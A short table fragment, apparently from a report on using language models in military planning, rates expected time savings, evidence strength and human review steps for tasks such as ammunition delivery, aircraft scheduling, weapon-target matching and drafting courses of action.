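| Plan ammunition deliveries (little need for an LLM) | A delivery plan in minutes | Projection, with commercial precedents for routing | Confirm stocks and roads with the units |
| Allocate aircraft (no LLM needed) | From 12 to 18 hours down to a few | Projection, with commercial precedents for scheduling | Planners review and adjust the schedule |
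| Match weapons to targets (outside the role) | Seconds instead of minutes for a first list | Moderate on speed, mixed on quality | A specialist chooses the weapon |
| Draft courses of action (outside the role) | About 18 minutes per tactical problem, before checking | Moderate on speed, weak on quality | Staff test every plan before the commander sees it |
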